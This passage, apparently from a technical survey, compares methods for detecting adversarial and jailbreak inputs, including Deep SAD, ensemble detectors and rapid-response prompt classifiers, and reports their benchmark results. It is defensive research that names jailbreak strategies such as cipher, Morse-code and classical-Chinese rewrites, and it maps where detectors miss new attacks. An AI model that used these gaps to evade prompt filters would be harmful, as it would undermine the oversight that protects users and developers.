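Liznerski and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by training a generator to alter each anomaly until the classifier classified it as normal. For the classifier trained with letters, the generator correctly turned anomalies into red digits or ones. For the other classifier, this roughly worked for a blue zero, but the altered versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight did not look normal. That classifier had apparently learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

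This clearly shows overfitting, but it doesn't show that training without anomalies would have worked better. Deep SVDD, which trains only on normal data, averaged 0.77 on the coloured digits across seven definitions of normal, about the same as the classifier trained on blue anomalies. The letters were also unusually good stand-ins because they were pen strokes in exactly the colours used in the test. Defenders can rarely find such a close match for unknown attacks.

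### Pushing known anomalies away

Deep SAD, one of the detectors in the study of scoring bias, uses real anomalies but keeps distance as its score. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, train a network $\phi$ that maps each input to a point, and fix a centre $c$ in advance. With $n$ clean inputs $x_i$ and $m$ labelled anomalies $\tilde{x}_j$, the network minimises

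$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\eta\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_j)-c\rVert^2}\right]$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first sum pulls clean inputs towards the centre. The second pushes known anomalies away and, like the penalty in the supervised autoencoder, matters most for those that are still close. The constant $\eta$ sets how much the anomalies count.

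An ordinary classifier works best if anomalies resemble each other. Deep SAD doesn't need them to, because its loss pushes anomalies away from the centre in any direction. The detector also scores new kinds of anomaly by their distance from the centre. A new anomaly may still land near the centre, though, because the network may have learned to ignore whatever makes it different.

Ruff and colleagues tested this by treating one class of images as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The labelled anomalies used in training came from one of the nine, so the detector first saw the other eight in the test. The table gives the average AUROC over all nine, for CIFAR-10 and for small images of clothing.

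| Labelled anomalies in training data | Deep SAD, CIFAR-10 | Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD, clothing | Classifier, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | – | 0.892 | – |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 | 0.900 | 0.744 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.905 | 0.768 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.677 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.910 | 0.814 |

On CIFAR-10, the improvement must extend to new anomalies. Even if Deep SAD ranked the known class perfectly at the 20% level, its AUROC on the other eight classes would average about 0.80, well above the 0.61 it reached without labels. It therefore beats both alternatives on CIFAR-10. On clothing images, the labels hardly helped, and a one-class SVM trained only on clean images reached 0.928, better than any version of Deep SAD. Ruff and colleagues gave the SVM an advantage by choosing its settings on part of the test data, so the true difference may be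 smaller.

Average performance can also hide losses. Ye and colleagues found that labels improved Deep SAD's detection of some anomalies but harmed its detection of others.

More variety in the labelled anomalies helped. In a test where a tenth of the supposedly clean CIFAR-10 data were unlabelled anomalies, Deep SAD's AUROC rose from 0.718 with one labelled class to 0.804 with five, while the total number of labels stayed the same. Part of that rise occurred because more of the test classes were then familiar. But Moayeri and Feizi, who tested only on new attacks, also found variety more useful than quantity.

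### How few labels are enough?

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 anomaly detection algorithms on 57 datasets, including medical records, fraud data and text. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most of the specialised methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data, such as Deep SAD, beat the best unsupervised method. Most ordinary classifiers needed labels for 10% to do the same. With 1% labelled, the median AUROC was 0.76 for the specialised methods and 0.61 for the classifiers.

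This result applies to kinds of anomaly already seen in training. Han and colleagues put 70% of each dataset into training and 30% into the test, with the same share of anomalies in both, and don't mention holding out any kind of anomaly. The labelled anomalies therefore come from the same mix as those in the test. The unsupervised methods also had to learn from data containing unlabelled anomalies, whereas a clean-only detector trains on clean data.

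Their experiment with artificial anomalies is more informative about when labels help. They generated four types:

- Local anomalies scatter more widely than the normal points around them.
- Global anomalies are spread evenly over the whole range of the data.
- Dependency anomalies have normal values but break the usual relationships between features.
- Clustered anomalies form a group of similar points away from normal data.

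Methods that used labels had an advantage only on clustered anomalies. On the other three types, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels, even though the test anomalies were of the same type as the labelled ones. On local anomalies, every method that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised one unless more than half of the anomalies were labelled. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples can represent the rest when anomalies are clustered, but not when they are scattered.

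When thousands of people copy one jailbreak template, their attacks are probably more like a cluster, so labels should help detect them. Jailbreaks that attackers write from scratch may be more scattered. But the unsupervised methods' advantage also depended on choosing the right one for each type of anomaly, and a defender who has never seen the attacks can't easily do so.

### Combining several detectors

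If detectors miss different attacks, combining them may overfit less than using any one alone. ENAD, built by Craighero and colleagues, takes scores from a one-class SVM, Mahalanobis distance and LID at several layers of an image classifier. Clean images define what is normal for the SVM and the Mahalanobis distance, but ENAD combines all the scores by logistic regression, with weights learned using attack examples.

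Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD, a weighted combination of three detectors, on BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks across two classifiers and three datasets, for 18 settings in total. When they fitted the weights on the same attack used in the test, ENAD had a higher AUROC than each of its components in all 18 settings. When they fitted everything on FGSM, ENAD had the highest AUROC in only seven, and one of its components, the one-class SVM, had the highest in nine.

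In one setting, BIM attacks on CIFAR-100 images with the DenseNet classifier, ENAD's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.603 when it was trained on FGSM. Mahalanobis distance alone still scored 0.981 after the same training, but LID scored 0.31, well below chance. The weights fitted on FGSM presumably gave LID too much influence.

Craighero and colleagues suggest averaging or voting as alternatives when the attack is unknown. Using only clean images, a developer could put the scores on a common scale and then average them. The average would be somewhat less accurate on known attacks because it includes uninformative scores, but it couldn't give extra weight to the layers that one particular attack disturbs.

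### Updating from a few examples

If developers can teach a detector a new attack soon after it appears, the detector doesn't need to recognise that attack in advance. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave their system one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at a range of harmful goals, and the team fine-tuned a prompt classifier on these and on harmless prompts.

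The success rate of new attacks fell by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions. One altered version, for example, used Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes. Text-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same examples also blocked most of the original attacks, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the altered ones.

These altered attacks are only partly new, because each uses a strategy found in the training examples. The classifier's refusals of harmless prompts barely increased, but Peng and colleagues measured them on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts that also supplied the harmless training data. The increase could be larger on harmless prompts from another source.

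Image detectors can also learn a new attack from very little data. Moayeri and Feizi's linear detector reached 77% accuracy on PGD attacks on images of house numbers after training on two examples, and 92% after 25. On ImageNet, with eight attacks at once, it needed 100 examples of each to reach 79%.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has updated a commercial prompt detector since April 2026. Once staff at the security company Sangfor confirm a new jailbreak technique and collect at least 30 examples, language models use them to work out rules for rewriting requests, such as how to turn one into classical Chinese. SESG applies these rules to both harmful and harmless requests, then retrains the detector on about 4,000 of the rewritten versions.

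Making half of the rewritten requests harmless addresses a problem described earlier, in which a classifier learned from 24 disguised attacks to flag any disguised prompt. With this mix, the classifier can no longer identify attacks by style alone. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over.

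The defender still has to notice the attack first. Ming and colleagues rely on people to find new jailbreak techniques, because they consider automatic detection unreliable. To find new harmful topics, SESG measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples and reports groups of at least 30 unusual conversations to staff. A novelty detector is better suited to flagging conversations for review than to blocking prompts, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time instead of turning a user away.

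Other systems automate more of the process or avoid retraining:

- Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use Mahalanobis distance to find unfamiliar prompts and update the detector on them. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates. But its original training data included some jailbreaks, and an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless, so updating on every one could teach the detector to block unusual users.
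- *From static to adaptive* (2025) stores a language model's internal states for past attacks and compares new prompts with them. This makes updates cheap, but Ming and colleagues argue that such memories generalise weakly to variants.
- *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether incoming attacks still resemble the known sources. When they stop doing so, it signals that the defender should add a new source or recalibrate, while another detector continues to screen individual prompts.

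Whether updating a detector with new attack examples works better than training it without attacks depends on how long each attack stays in use. Suppose a clean-only detector always catches 50% of a new attack, while a supervised one catches 10% before an update and 95% after it. If attackers use the method steadily for 30 days and the update takes two, the supervised detector catches 89% overall. It catches more than the clean-only detector unless the update takes longer than about 16 days. But if attackers switch methods after three days, the supervised detector catches only 38%. A clean-only detector is therefore most useful against attacks that change faster than developers can respond, and in the days before each update.

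### What each option requires

| Option | What it needs | Known attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Broad, realistic stand-ins | No specific benefit | Helps if the stand-ins differ from clean data in the same ways as the attacks; weak on subtle changes |
| Deep SAD | Clean data and some labelled attacks | Usually a clear gain | Large average gain on CIFAR-10, almost none on clothing; some kinds can become harder to detect |
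| Combined scores with fitted weights (ENAD) | Several detectors and attacks for the weights | Better than any single component | One component that ranks inputs in the wrong order can spoil the result |
| Many varied attacks | A few examples of each method | Moderate gain from few examples | Better than many examples of one attack; gaps remain for unusual attacks |
| Rapid updating | Monitoring, a few examples of each new attack and matching harmless inputs | Very high after an update | Little protection until somebody notices the attack |
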